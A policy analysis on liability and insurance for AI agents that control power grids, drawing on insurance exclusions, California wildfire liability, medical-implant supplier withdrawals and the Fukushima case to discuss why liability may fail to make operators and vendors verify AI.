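### How insurers treat AI now

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026 was in policies that neither named the risk nor charged for it. Insurers call this silent coverage. Courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favor, so many of these policies might pay. If they do, the customer has less reason to check the AI, because it has passed on its loss, and the insurer hasn't checked the AI either.

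Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions. It cites an April news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the CSIS report.

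Insurers may not be using the exclusions, even though they have been approved. The insurer AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so. It's also unclear how the wording would apply to the grid. An agent built on a large language model would probably count as generative AI, but a specialized switching program that produces no text might not. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for AI agents, which could make it clear that the operator isn't covered.

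Some exclusions are much broader. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the factory's lawyers alleged that AI had caused the blackout, the operator could lose its cover, even if the real cause was a broken relay.

A blanket exclusion for AI gives the operator no reason to verify an agent, because it applies equally to one that has passed every test and one that nobody has tested. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively banned. The exclusion might therefore keep AI out of a small utility whose lenders insist on full insurance. That could make infrastructure safer, but it could also keep out AI that prevents outages.

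An October 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, explains much of this caution. It compared generative AI with nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. According to CSIS, AI failed three, had significant problems with five and met one. It failed on the largest possible loss because a defect in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. It failed another criterion because customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI. CSIS names the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another, and insurers have poor records of both.

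The Geneva Association also published a grid, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of business insurance. Insurers generally covered 13 of the 112 combinations, offered limited cover for 9 and excluded the other 90. Some of those exclusions are to be expected, since an employment policy isn't meant to pay for a stolen patent. Insurers still covered injury and physical damage caused by defective AI. Victims have the best chance of recovering these losses in court, so the patient's family and the factory could be claiming against a policy that pays. The new exclusions could remove that cover, because some of them apply to general liability policies, which insure against these losses.

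The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as happened with cyber insurance. They may well be right about the market, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and it did so without insurers requiring most customers to prove that they were secure.

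### Why small policies lead to little checking

Firms can already buy insurance written specifically for AI, but not much of it. Among the specialist firms, Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to the *Financial Times*. If the vendor in the running example owed the full $200 million that victims might recover, the largest specialist policy would pay a quarter of it.

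Small policies also give insurers less reason to check. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A typical premium for insurance against mistakes in technology products is 0.3% to 3% of the policy's limit, or $150,000 to $1.5 million a year for a $50 million policy. An insurer that spent $1 million a year examining one customer's agent would usually lose money, so it needs a cheap test or a customer who will pay for testing.

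Large AI companies can also insure themselves through a captive, which is an insurance company that the firm owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives. A captive can save money, but it doesn't bring in an outsider with a financial reason to look for faults.

### Policies that leave out blackouts

An operator whose insurance covers AI might still have no cover for a blackout. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude critical infrastructure failure, though he doesn't quote one. The wording of these exclusions varies, and the details matter a great deal in the running example.

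The Insurance Services Office has long published an optional general liability exclusion for firms that supply electricity, gas or water. It removes cover for injury and property damage caused by a failure to supply enough of them, unless the failure results from sudden, accidental damage to the equipment that produces or carries the supply. An operator with this exclusion would be covered if an exploding transformer caused a blackout, but probably not if an AI agent caused one by opening the wrong switches, because the equipment would be undamaged. A large utility may be able to negotiate better terms.

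Many cyber policies exclude losses from a failure of power, telecommunications or internet service that the policyholder doesn't control. This exclusion mainly hurts the victims. A shop with such a policy couldn't claim for the day its card machines had no power. The exclusion may not affect the operator, which controls its own grid. The vendor's position is less certain, since its agent was giving the commands but the grid belonged to somebody else.

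Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair another state's ability to function. This exclusion would matter if a foreign government's AI agent took down the grid, but it wouldn't apply to an ordinary mistake.

Insurers that write these clauses mostly fear having to pay many claims at once. The industry could easily pay for a single $1.2 billion blackout. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, but not a wider collapse of infrastructure. An insurer could therefore safely cover one operator's blackout, as long as it didn't also cover too many other operators that relied on the same model.

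These exclusions weaken the argument that insurers will make firms verify, but they don't always make firms less careful. An exclusion removes the insurer's reason to inspect, but it also removes the moral hazard, because the operator again pays for its own mistakes. A large operator then has about 7% of the total loss at stake, the same as if it had no insurance.

The vendor is a bigger concern. If its $50 million policy covered the blackout and the vendor would certainly be liable for at least that much, the verification programme would save the insurer $200,000 a year. That might be enough for the insurer to ask for some cheap tests. If the policy excluded blackouts, the programme would save the insurer nothing, and the vendor would have only its own $20 million to lose. The victims could collect $20 million instead of $70 million.

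### Policies that require testing

A few insurers make customers test their AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the AI does worse. Munich Re evaluated one AI tool for screening mortgages before agreeing to insure its performance.

AIUC requires certification against its AIUC-1 standard, and independent testers re-examine the customer's agent every quarter. The retesting addresses one weakness of the cyber questionnaires, which could be out of date within weeks. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. It's too early to know whether certified agents cause fewer losses. AIUC has its own money at risk if the standard is too weak, but it also needs a standard easy enough to meet that customers will buy.

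Other products require less of customers. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI, which is closer to the old approach to cyber insurance. AXA XL added cover for generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. The operator in the running example licensed its agent from a vendor, so it might not qualify.

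The best-known examples of insurers testing AI come from outside the utility industry, and their methods would be hard to apply within it. A mortgage tool makes thousands of decisions, so its error rate is easy to measure, but the grid agent might run for years before a dangerous command got through. An insurer could instead count how many dangerous commands the protective device blocked each month. If the number rose after a software update, the insurer could raise the premium or require the operator to return to the old version, long before anybody lost power.

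An insurer owned by utilities is the most likely to try this. American energy companies set up such a mutual, AEGIS, in 1975, and it sells them liability insurance and advises them on safety. A mutual has less to lose if rivals copy its work, because its customers own it and share the savings. It could pay for one set of tests on a widely used agent and give the results to every member. As in the earlier example of ten operators, sharing the cost could make the more expensive precautions worth buying.

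## How have operators and suppliers reacted to large liability before?

Large liability has made some operators more careful, but they have also protected themselves by cutting off customers, and some suppliers have stopped selling. The best evidence on operators comes from California, where electric utilities must pay for fires that their equipment starts. The largest, PG&E, now starts fewer than half as many fires in high-risk areas as it did around 2020. The best evidence on suppliers comes from medical implants, where lawsuits against makers of raw materials led to a large fall in patents for new devices. Neither case involves AI, so applying either one to an AI agent on a power grid takes some guesswork.

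### Paying for fires without fault

California's constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes or damages their property for public use. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, owners can claim this compensation for damage from public works even if nobody was careless, because everyone who benefits from the works should share the cost. The California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) explains that state courts extended the doctrine to private utilities because the utilities can spread the cost across customers' bills and their power lines also serve the public. No other state applies the doctrine to private utilities.

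Suppose the agent in the running example had switched on a line during a windstorm and set a town on fire. In California, the operator would have to pay for every burned building, even if it had tested the agent thoroughly. Families of people killed in the fire would have to prove negligence, because this strict liability covers only property.

The utility can then ask its regulator to let it recover the money from customers. The regulator agrees if the utility managed its system prudently. Victims don't have to prove fault, but shareholders pay only if the regulator finds fault, so for them the rule works more like negligence than strict liability. After fires in 2007, San Diego Gas & Electric paid about $2.4 billion in claims and costs and asked to recover the last $379 million from customers. The regulator refused in 2017, which showed other utilities that their shareholders might have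 to pay.

### PG&E's bankruptcy and the Eaton fire

Fires in 2017 and 2018 left PG&E with about $30 billion of liabilities, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. The deadliest was the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people after a worn hook broke on an old transmission tower. PG&E agreed to pay victims $13.5 billion, about half of it in its own shares, and to pay insurers $11 billion and public bodies $1 billion. The trust that handled the victims' claims has paid them about 70% of what it decided they were owed.

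Lawmakers responded in 2019 with a $21 billion wildfire fund for the three big private utilities. Shareholders and customers each provide half, with customers paying through a surcharge until 2035. A utility needs a state safety certificate to get the fund's full protection. The regulator then presumes the utility acted prudently unless somebody raises serious doubt. If the regulator still finds fault, the law usually caps what shareholders must repay at a fifth of the equity invested in the utility's wires.

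The fund's biggest test is the Eaton fire of January 2025, which killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. The county fire department concluded that electricity had arced on an out-of-service Southern California Edison tower, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026). The victims' lawyers say a surge on a nearby live line briefly re-energized the idle line. Edison argues that inverse condemnation doesn't apply, because a line unused since 1971 no longer serves the public. In October 2026 a judge refused to rule for Edison on that issue without a trial, which she set for late January.

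In the meantime, Edison has begun paying victims through a voluntary program. The company reported in July that the program had received more than 4,000 claims and paid more than 2,400 claimants (Southern California Edison, 2026). Stock analysts quoted by Utility Dive put Edison's potential liability at $13.5 billion, while the fund's own estimate of what it will pay is "tens of billions", according to E&E News' *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs*. If the cap applies, Edison's shareholders would have to repay at most about $4 billion, or about 30% of the analysts' estimate. That is still far more than a New York operator could expect to pay for a blackout.

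### What the utilities changed

PG&E's four main precautions have been cutting power before dangerous winds, clearing more trees, burying lines and using "fast-trip" settings on circuit breakers. If a branch touches a power line, current flows through the branch to the ground and can throw sparks. A circuit breaker normally waits briefly before cutting the power, in case the fault clears. On fast-trip settings it reacts within a tenth of a second, which leaves less time for a fire to start.

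Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, measured how well these precautions work. They used fires from 2015 to 2019 to train a model that predicts each circuit's daily chance of starting a fire without the new measures, then compared circuits and days with similar predicted risk. They could make this comparison for tree clearing because PG&E had failed to clear its most dangerous circuits first, which left similar ones uncleared.

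| Precaution | Effect on fires started by trees touching lines | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% fewer on high-risk days | Sudden outages |
| Extra tree clearing | 48% fewer on high-risk days | Trees grow back |
| Planned power cuts | None while the line is off (assumed) | Long outages |
| Buried lines | None (assumed) | About $3 million to $4 million per mile |

The estimate for fast-trip settings is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 90%. The interval for tree clearing runs from 3% to 73%, so the benefit of clearing could be small. Warner and colleagues estimate that there would have been about 4.5 times as many of these fires in 2022 and 2023 without any of the precautions. Fast-trip settings account for about 80% of the reduction.

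The improvement seems to have lasted. PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) lists 57 ignitions in high-risk areas in 2025, the fewest since records began in 2015 and about 58% below the average for 2019 to 2021. The company mostly credits fast trips and planned power cuts. It also buried 334 miles of line that year and inspected equipment more than 279,000 times. But it estimates that all its work to strengthen lines in 2025 reduced wildfire risk by only 5.4%.

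Ignition counts measure everyday care better than they measure protection against catastrophe. Only one of PG&E's fires in 2025 burned ten acres or more, down from 11 the year before, but a single severe fire could do more damage than all the others combined. The Eaton fire apparently came from a line that was not in use, so faster breakers on working lines would not necessarily have prevented it. An operator could make a similar mistake with AI by testing the agent's everyday commands thoroughly but forgetting an old connection that still lets it reach a switch.

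### Customers in the dark

The precautions that reduced fires most worked by turning off the power. In October 2019, PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses in a single shutoff because it expected high winds. The regulator later penalized it $106 million for handling that month's shutoffs badly. PG&E planned only four such shutoffs in 2025. Fast trips happen without warning, and the customers they affected that year lost power for an average of 137 minutes.

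A utility may cut power too readily because it can owe billions for a fire and nothing for a planned outage. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), the California Supreme Court blocked a $2.5 billion suit by customers who said that PG&E's poor maintenance had made the 2019 shutoffs necessary. The court held that such a suit would interfere with the regulator's supervision of shutoffs.

Suppose cutting power to 100,000 households for 12 hours would prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion fire. The cut avoids $1 million of expected fire damage. But the households would pay about $2.6 million to keep their power, at the Texas survey's value of $25.50 each, so the cut does more harm than good. A utility that had to pay for the fire would cut the power anyway, because it would save $1 million on average and lose only a few hundred thousand dollars in sales, though a regulator might stop it.

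### Was it liability or regulation?

San Diego Gas & Electric provides the clearest evidence that liability can change an operator's behavior without an order from its regulator. In 2008, facing claims from the 2007 fires, it asked for permission to cut power in dangerous winds. The regulator refused in 2009 because of the harm to customers, and did not allow such cuts until 2012, when it attached conditions.

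PG&E's response is harder to interpret. A 2018 law required utilities to submit wildfire plans. The 2019 law set up a safety office to check them, tied executives' pay to safety and let utilities recover the cost of precautions more quickly. PG&E appears to have introduced fast-trip settings in 2021 on its own initiative, but the company was on criminal probation over the San Bruno gas explosion at the time, and the judge regularly questioned it about fires. Each of these pressures could explain part of the improvement, and no study seems to have separated their effects.

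The timing suggests that the legal rule alone wasn't enough. A California court had applied inverse condemnation to a private utility by 1999, but utilities took precautions on this scale only about twenty years later, after PG&E's bankruptcy and the regulator's refusal to let San Diego Gas & Electric pass wildfire costs on to its customers. Utilities in other western states soon wrote wildfire plans too. They weren't subject to California's strict liability rule but could still face very large negligence claims, as an Oregon jury's 2023 verdict against PacifiCorp showed. Executives probably react more to the prospect of a large loss than to the details of the legal rule.

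### Who paid for the safety

California's three big utilities paid about $38 billion in wildfire compensation between 2017 and 2024. Injured parties received 56% of it, insurers 40% and public bodies 4% (Dixon 2026, *Utilities Paid Approximately $38 Billion in Compensation Between 2017 and 2024*). The insurers' share reimbursed them for claims they had already paid to homeowners.

Customers pay for most of the precautions. Warner and colleagues report that the three utilities spend $9 billion a year on reducing wildfire risk, almost double the amount in 2020. That is about $800 a year for each of the roughly 11 million households they serve, although businesses pay part of it and the utilities spread the cost of construction over decades. California's Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that wildfire costs made up about 7% to 13% of a typical household's bill in 2023.

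Some of this money could have bought more safety. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so it has a reason to prefer expensive construction to cheap changes in settings. PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles of line, which could cost customers up to $60 billion. Warner and colleagues estimate that fast-trip settings and planned power cuts could prevent as much damage to buildings with little or no burying, and save about $30 billion after counting the cost of extra outages. Counting deaths and smoke, which they left out, would strengthen the case for burying some lines. But Synapse Energy's *PG&E's Undergrounding Program Benefits Shareholders More Than It Reduces Wildfire Risk* found that of 192 miles PG&E buried under its newer risk model, only 35% were in the most dangerous tenth of the network.

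The same incentive could distort spending on AI safety. A utility might prefer a new $50 million control center to the $200,000-a-year protective device, because it could earn a return on the building and also cite the spending as evidence of care.

Large liability also creates pressure to change the law. In August 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed reducing what utilities owe some victims and barring insurers from suing them for reimbursement. *After weeks of pushback, Newsom drops his utility wildfire cost plan* (Kuang and Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that his administration worried the cost of fires was deterring investors. Fire survivors protested, insurers warned of higher premiums, and legislators rejected the plan. The narrower deal that replaced it offers victims faster payment and denies utility chief executives their bonuses in years when their companies cause fatal fires. *California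 Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms after blocking key parts* (Austin, 2026) reports that Newsom thought the deal failed to settle who should pay for the fires.

### When suppliers stopped selling

Utilities have a legal duty to serve their customers, so they can't respond to liability by leaving the market, but suppliers usually can. In the 1980s Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw implants, used about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont in each implant. DuPont earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales. The implants began to break apart inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

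Suppliers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, including heart valves and pacemakers, and other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued. Many of the rest wanted the buyer to promise to cover their legal costs and to prove that it could afford to.

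Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared the number of implant patents with the number of patents for other medical devices, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. To identify the implant patents, they used software to search the text of medical device patents for technologies that mostly involved implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failure of those products might by itself have reduced new ideas for them.

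Implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, so the fall probably wasn't just the continuation of an earlier decline. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which found it easier to buy materials abroad. Patients' wariness of all implants probably doesn't explain that difference, because it would have hurt foreign firms too. Approvals of new implants by the US drug and device regulator also fell.

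The suppliers were barely affected. Galasso and Luo found no fall in patents for the polymers, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the polymers' market. They explain the suppliers' choice with a model in which implant makers differ in how much they would pay for a unit of material, with these amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price *p*, the supplier sells 1 − *p* units. If each unit brings an expected liability of *l*, the supplier's profit is (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. At that price it sells (1 − *l*)/2 units, so as *l* rises, the price rises and sales fall. Once *l* reaches 1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market.

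In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of raw materials unless they helped to design or make the implant or their material was defective. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years. Galasso and Luo present the recovery only as an illustration, since other things changed too, but it fits their explanation.

The study doesn't show that the lawsuits did more harm than good, because fewer patents may mean fewer dangerous implants as well as fewer useful ones. Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure doesn't fully subtract the injuries patients may have avoided. But the decline affected both the most-cited and the least-cited patents, which suggests that suppliers were not selectively blocking bad ideas.

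Liability doesn't always have this effect. Galasso and Luo found in 2017 that medical device patents fell in states that made doctors harder to sue, probably because doctors there had less reason to buy safer equipment. Their *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* reports that lawsuits over a type of device led both the firms sued and their competitors to launch fewer new products of that type, but patenting did not slow. Liability seems most likely to drive a firm away when risky customers bring in little of its revenue.

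### Does liability reduce accidents?

Economists have argued for decades about how operators and suppliers react to large liability. Much of the best evidence comes from US states that changed their liability laws at different times, so researchers can compare accidents in states that did and didn't change them.

Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that, between 2003 and 2006, capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases. Complications that good hospital care can often prevent, such as infections and injuries during surgery, gradually became more common in those states than in states without new caps. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits had been making hospitals more careful.

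Rubin and Shepherd (2007) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accidents in general. They studied deaths from accidents other than car crashes between 1981 and 2000 and found that several laws limiting liability were associated with fewer deaths. They estimated that such reforms had saved about 24,000 lives overall. They suggest that lower liability made medicines, safety equipment and doctors' services cheaper, so people used more of them. However, one of the reforms was linked to more deaths, and the states that limit liability may also differ from the rest in ways that affect accidents.

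The hospital study is probably the better guide to whether a defendant takes care, because it counts harms the defendant could have prevented. Rubin and Shepherd's result is a useful warning about products that prevent accidents. If liability kept an AI system like Entergy Louisiana's off the grid, customers would suffer outages it could have prevented, and nobody would sue over them. But neither study covered disasters as rare as a regional blackout. Unlike a hospital, which sees the results of carelessness every month, a grid operator might never see them.

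### What this suggests for AI

An operator that expected to pay for most of the damage from a blackout would probably verify its AI agent more thoroughly, just as PG&E did more to prevent fires. It would likely start with cheap technical limits such as the protective device, which, like a fast-trip breaker, stops a fault quickly whatever the cause. The Oxford researchers reported reluctance among grid operators, which suggests that some are already cautious.

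The developer of the underlying model might react more like DuPont. In the running example, it earns $200,000 a year from the vendor. If it had to pay the $200 million that victims could recover, a 1 in 200 annual chance of the blackout would cost it an average of $1 million a year. Even if verification cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected damages would equal its fee. The developer could raise its price or refuse to supply grid-control products. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw, because the harm is hard to predict and many firms that build products are small enough to go bankrupt.

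No model developer is publicly known to have stopped selling to utilities for fear of liability, but some restrict what customers may do with their models. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, forbids using the model to operate critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2025 policy was less strict, requiring human review. These rules may reflect concern about safety, and Meta's rule predates Llama 4, so they don't prove that liability is already changing behavior.

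A ban in a contract is also much weaker than a refusal to sell. DuPont told implant makers for decades that its materials weren't made for medical use, but it kept supplying them, and patients sued it anyway. A developer that bans grid control but never checks how customers use its AI agent would keep the revenue and gain a legal defense, while the agent went on switching power lines. If courts rejected that defense, developers would have more reason to check, and some would probably leave the market.

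Larger liability could also lead to more human approvals given without real review. In California, AI agents review 500 or more outage requests each night, and people make the final decisions. At one minute per request, those decisions would take more than eight hours. Nothing suggests that the staff there approve requests carelessly, but an operator with fewer people would be tempted to approve them in bulk, especially if a signature were enough to satisfy both the model developer's terms and a court.

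Needless shutdowns are likely if a vendor is liable when its agent gives a wrong command but not when the agent fails to act when it should. The vendor would then design the agent to stop and call a human whenever it was slightly unsure. That would usually be safe, but in an emergency like the one in Ohio in 2003, an agent that waited for permission to cut off customers could make the blackout much larger.

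Liability could also lead firms to keep fewer records, as lawyers for firms with cyber insurance have sometimes encouraged. An operator might delete its AI agent's logs after 30 days, or have its lawyers commission tests of the agent so that it could try to keep the results confidential. There is no good public evidence yet of utilities doing this with AI, partly because they rarely publish their contracts with vendors. California's wildfire rules, by contrast, encourage utilities to keep records. A utility that wants customers to cover the cost of a fire may have to show its regulator that it acted prudently, which is difficult without records.

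## Why might the threat of liability fail to deter?

Even if courts awarded the victims of a blackout every dollar they lost, the threat of paying might not make firms careful. A vendor has little reason to prevent a loss far larger than it could pay. Operators are usually richer, but they can often pass the cost to their customers or expect the government to rescue them. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each problem weakens deterrence, assuming full damages.

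| Why deterrence may fail | Operators | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| The loss exceeds what the firm can pay | Some effect | Large effect |
| The firm expects a rescue | Large effect | Small effect |
| Customers pay the bill | Large effect | Small effect |
| Managers leave before the loss | Some effect | Some effect |
| Competition rewards speed | Small effect | Large effect |
| Nobody can prove the cause | Small effect | Large effect |
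| The culprit is out of reach | Some effect | Large effect for foreign firms |
| Rivals share the benefit of safety research | Small effect | Large effect |

### Losses larger than the firm

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. He also imagines an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage, partly because it has only $100 million to lose.

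Suppose a larger vendor than the one in earlier sections sells its agent to 50 grids. A faulty update makes the agent issue the wrong command on all of them, causing a loss of $1.2 billion per grid, or $60 billion in total. If this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, society's expected loss is $60 million a year. The vendor is worth $2 billion, counting its future profits, and can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $2 million a year. A precaution that removes the risk for $10 million a year would save society six times its cost, but would leave the vendor at least $8 million a year worse off.

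In Shavell's notation, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident when the firm takes care that costs *x*, *L* is the loss, and *y* is what the firm owns. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A strictly liable firm that cares only about its average costs minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The vendor has a thirtieth of the loss at stake, so it stops spending on safety when another dollar would still prevent $30 of harm. It may also sell the agent to grids that would be better off without it.

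Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful firm escapes liability under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The last column shows the cost of each program plus the damages the developer could expect to pay under strict liability.

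| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic program, although the comprehensive one is much better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programs, but his numbers support this only for the advanced one. If a court accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise face. But if the court insisted on the comprehensive program,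 the developer would save money by keeping the basic one and risking a lawsuit, so the higher legal standard would produce less care.

Like the smaller vendor in the insurance example, this vendor has little reason to insure. A fair premium would be $60 million a year, and $58 million of that would pay for losses the vendor would never bear itself. It probably couldn't buy that much cover anyway. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest insurance policies at about $10 billion.

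The best reply is that the vendor's customers may be able to pay even if the vendor can't. Each of the 50 operators faces a loss of $1.2 billion, which a large utility could survive. At an annual chance of 1 in 1,000, each operator's expected loss is $1.2 million a year, while an equal share of the $10 million precaution would be $200,000. The operators would pay that much more for a safer agent, as long as they could check that the vendor had taken the precaution.

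Many AI companies are also far richer than this vendor. Trout noted in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so any of them could probably pay $60 billion. It is less clear whether specialist AI firms could. By his figures, investors then valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, but neither was profitable. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost an estimated $5 billion. A company without profits could pay $60 billion only if investors put in more money. Both companies' revenue was growing fast, so these figures have dated quickly. Trout expected such firms to turn out either very judgment-proof or hardly judgment-proof at all.

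He concluded that inability to pay is not the main problem with the big developers. But he tested them against a loss of $20 billion, roughly the most he thought a company could insure, and his conclusion is less secure for a loss three times as large. A rich company can also sell a risky product through a subsidiary with few assets. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents for the judgment-proof effect. One of those studies, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), found that small firms had multiplied in hazardous industries, apparently because they shielded larger firms' assets from victims' claims.

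A disaster can make a firm even less careful. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for trial, which could take years. If it does nothing, it will probably go bankrupt, and a second disaster would cost it almost nothing extra, so it may gamble on a risky new product that could earn enough to save it.

### Expected rescue: Tepco

Japanese law made nuclear plant operators pay for nuclear accidents without proof of fault and without an upper limit. In 2008, a study for Tepco, the utility that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, far above the plant's defenses. Managers asked outside engineers to study the question further, and Tepco had built no new sea wall when a tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011.

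The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident at ¥23.4 trillion, or about $160 billion at the time of the estimate. Before the accident, Tepco had net assets of around ¥2.5 trillion and ¥120 billion of compulsory cover for the plant. Although its liability was unlimited, these could pay for only about a tenth of the loss.

The government set up a fund to help Tepco compensate victims, and in 2012 it paid ¥1 trillion for majority control of the company. Tepco and other nuclear operators must pay money back into the fund over decades, partly from customers' electricity bills. Tepco kept repaying its bonds. If lenders expect the state to support a utility in this way, they have little reason to ask whether it is taking a risk that could bankrupt it.

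Shareholders also sued Tepco's former directors on the company's behalf. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, almost $100 billion, which was more than they could ever have paid. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, finding that the directors had lacked sufficient grounds to foresee such a tsunami.

It is hard to tell whether the prospect of a rescue made Tepco careless, because its managers may have just doubted the 2008 calculation. The rescue did little for the owners, whose shares lost more than 90% of their value, and Tepco's president resigned. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about AI developers, whose executives could lose money, status and power in an insolvency even if the government stepped in. The expectation of a rescue therefore probably weakens pressure from lenders more than pressure on managers.

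Liability may fail to deter a company that is too important to fail. This mainly affects operators, because a government can't let a city go without power the way it can let a software company close. It can, however, keep the service running without rescuing the shareholders. PG&E kept supplying electricity throughout its bankruptcy. A vendor might also become too important to fail if its agent ran 50 grids and nobody else could take over quickly.

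### When customers pay the bill

A regulated utility may be able to add damages to its customers' bills. Suppose the operator in the running example owes the full $1.2 billion after a blackout, but its regulator lets it recover 80% from customers. The $1 million verification programme still saves society $4.8 million a year, but it saves shareholders only $960,000, so the operator turns it down.

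Letting an operator pass the cost of precautions on to customers strengthens its incentive to take them. If customers also paid for the programme, shareholders would gain $960,000 a year and pay nothing. A regulator could therefore preserve much of the incentive by letting the operator charge customers for precautions but not for damages it should have avoided, as California's regulator tries to do with wildfires.

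A vendor can also raise its prices to cover damages, but this weakens deterrence less than when a utility does so. If a dangerous agent costs $1 million a year more than a safe one because its maker expects to pay damages, operators have a reason to buy the safe one. Households usually can't switch to another grid when their utility raises its prices.

Publicly owned operators have no private shareholders, so customers or taxpayers pay all the damages. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, doubts that liability would change officials' decisions much even if governments gave up their immunity, because officials respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. Officials may still fear a blackout, since voters notice one immediately. But the political damage depends on how angry voters are, which may have little to do with whether the operator tested its AI agent.

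### Short careers and fast competitors

Even if a firm would have to pay for all the damage from a failure, the people who make its decisions may have left by then. If the chance of a blackout is 1 in 200 each year, a manager who stays for five years has a 97.5% chance of leaving before one happens. Skipping the verification programme would save the operator $5 million and probably make that manager look efficient.

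Trout adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Insurance can help because companies pay higher premiums before a disaster happens. But Trout notes that underwriters may write risky policies to increase this year's sales and leave the claims to their successors.

Competition is mostly a problem for vendors and model developers, since a grid operator usually has no rival in its area. Trout argues that competition encourages the kinds of safety that customers notice. Developers work hard to make AI models invent fewer facts because that wins sales, but protection against a disaster that may never happen attracts few customers, especially if most of the victims would be strangers to them.

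A start-up's fear of going out of business weakens the deterrent further. Suppose a vendor has a 20% chance of running out of money this year. Releasing its agent three months early would cut that to 15%, while spending those months on testing would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruinous liability. Early release therefore improves the company's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for testing. Ruinous liability would have to be far more likely to change the decision.

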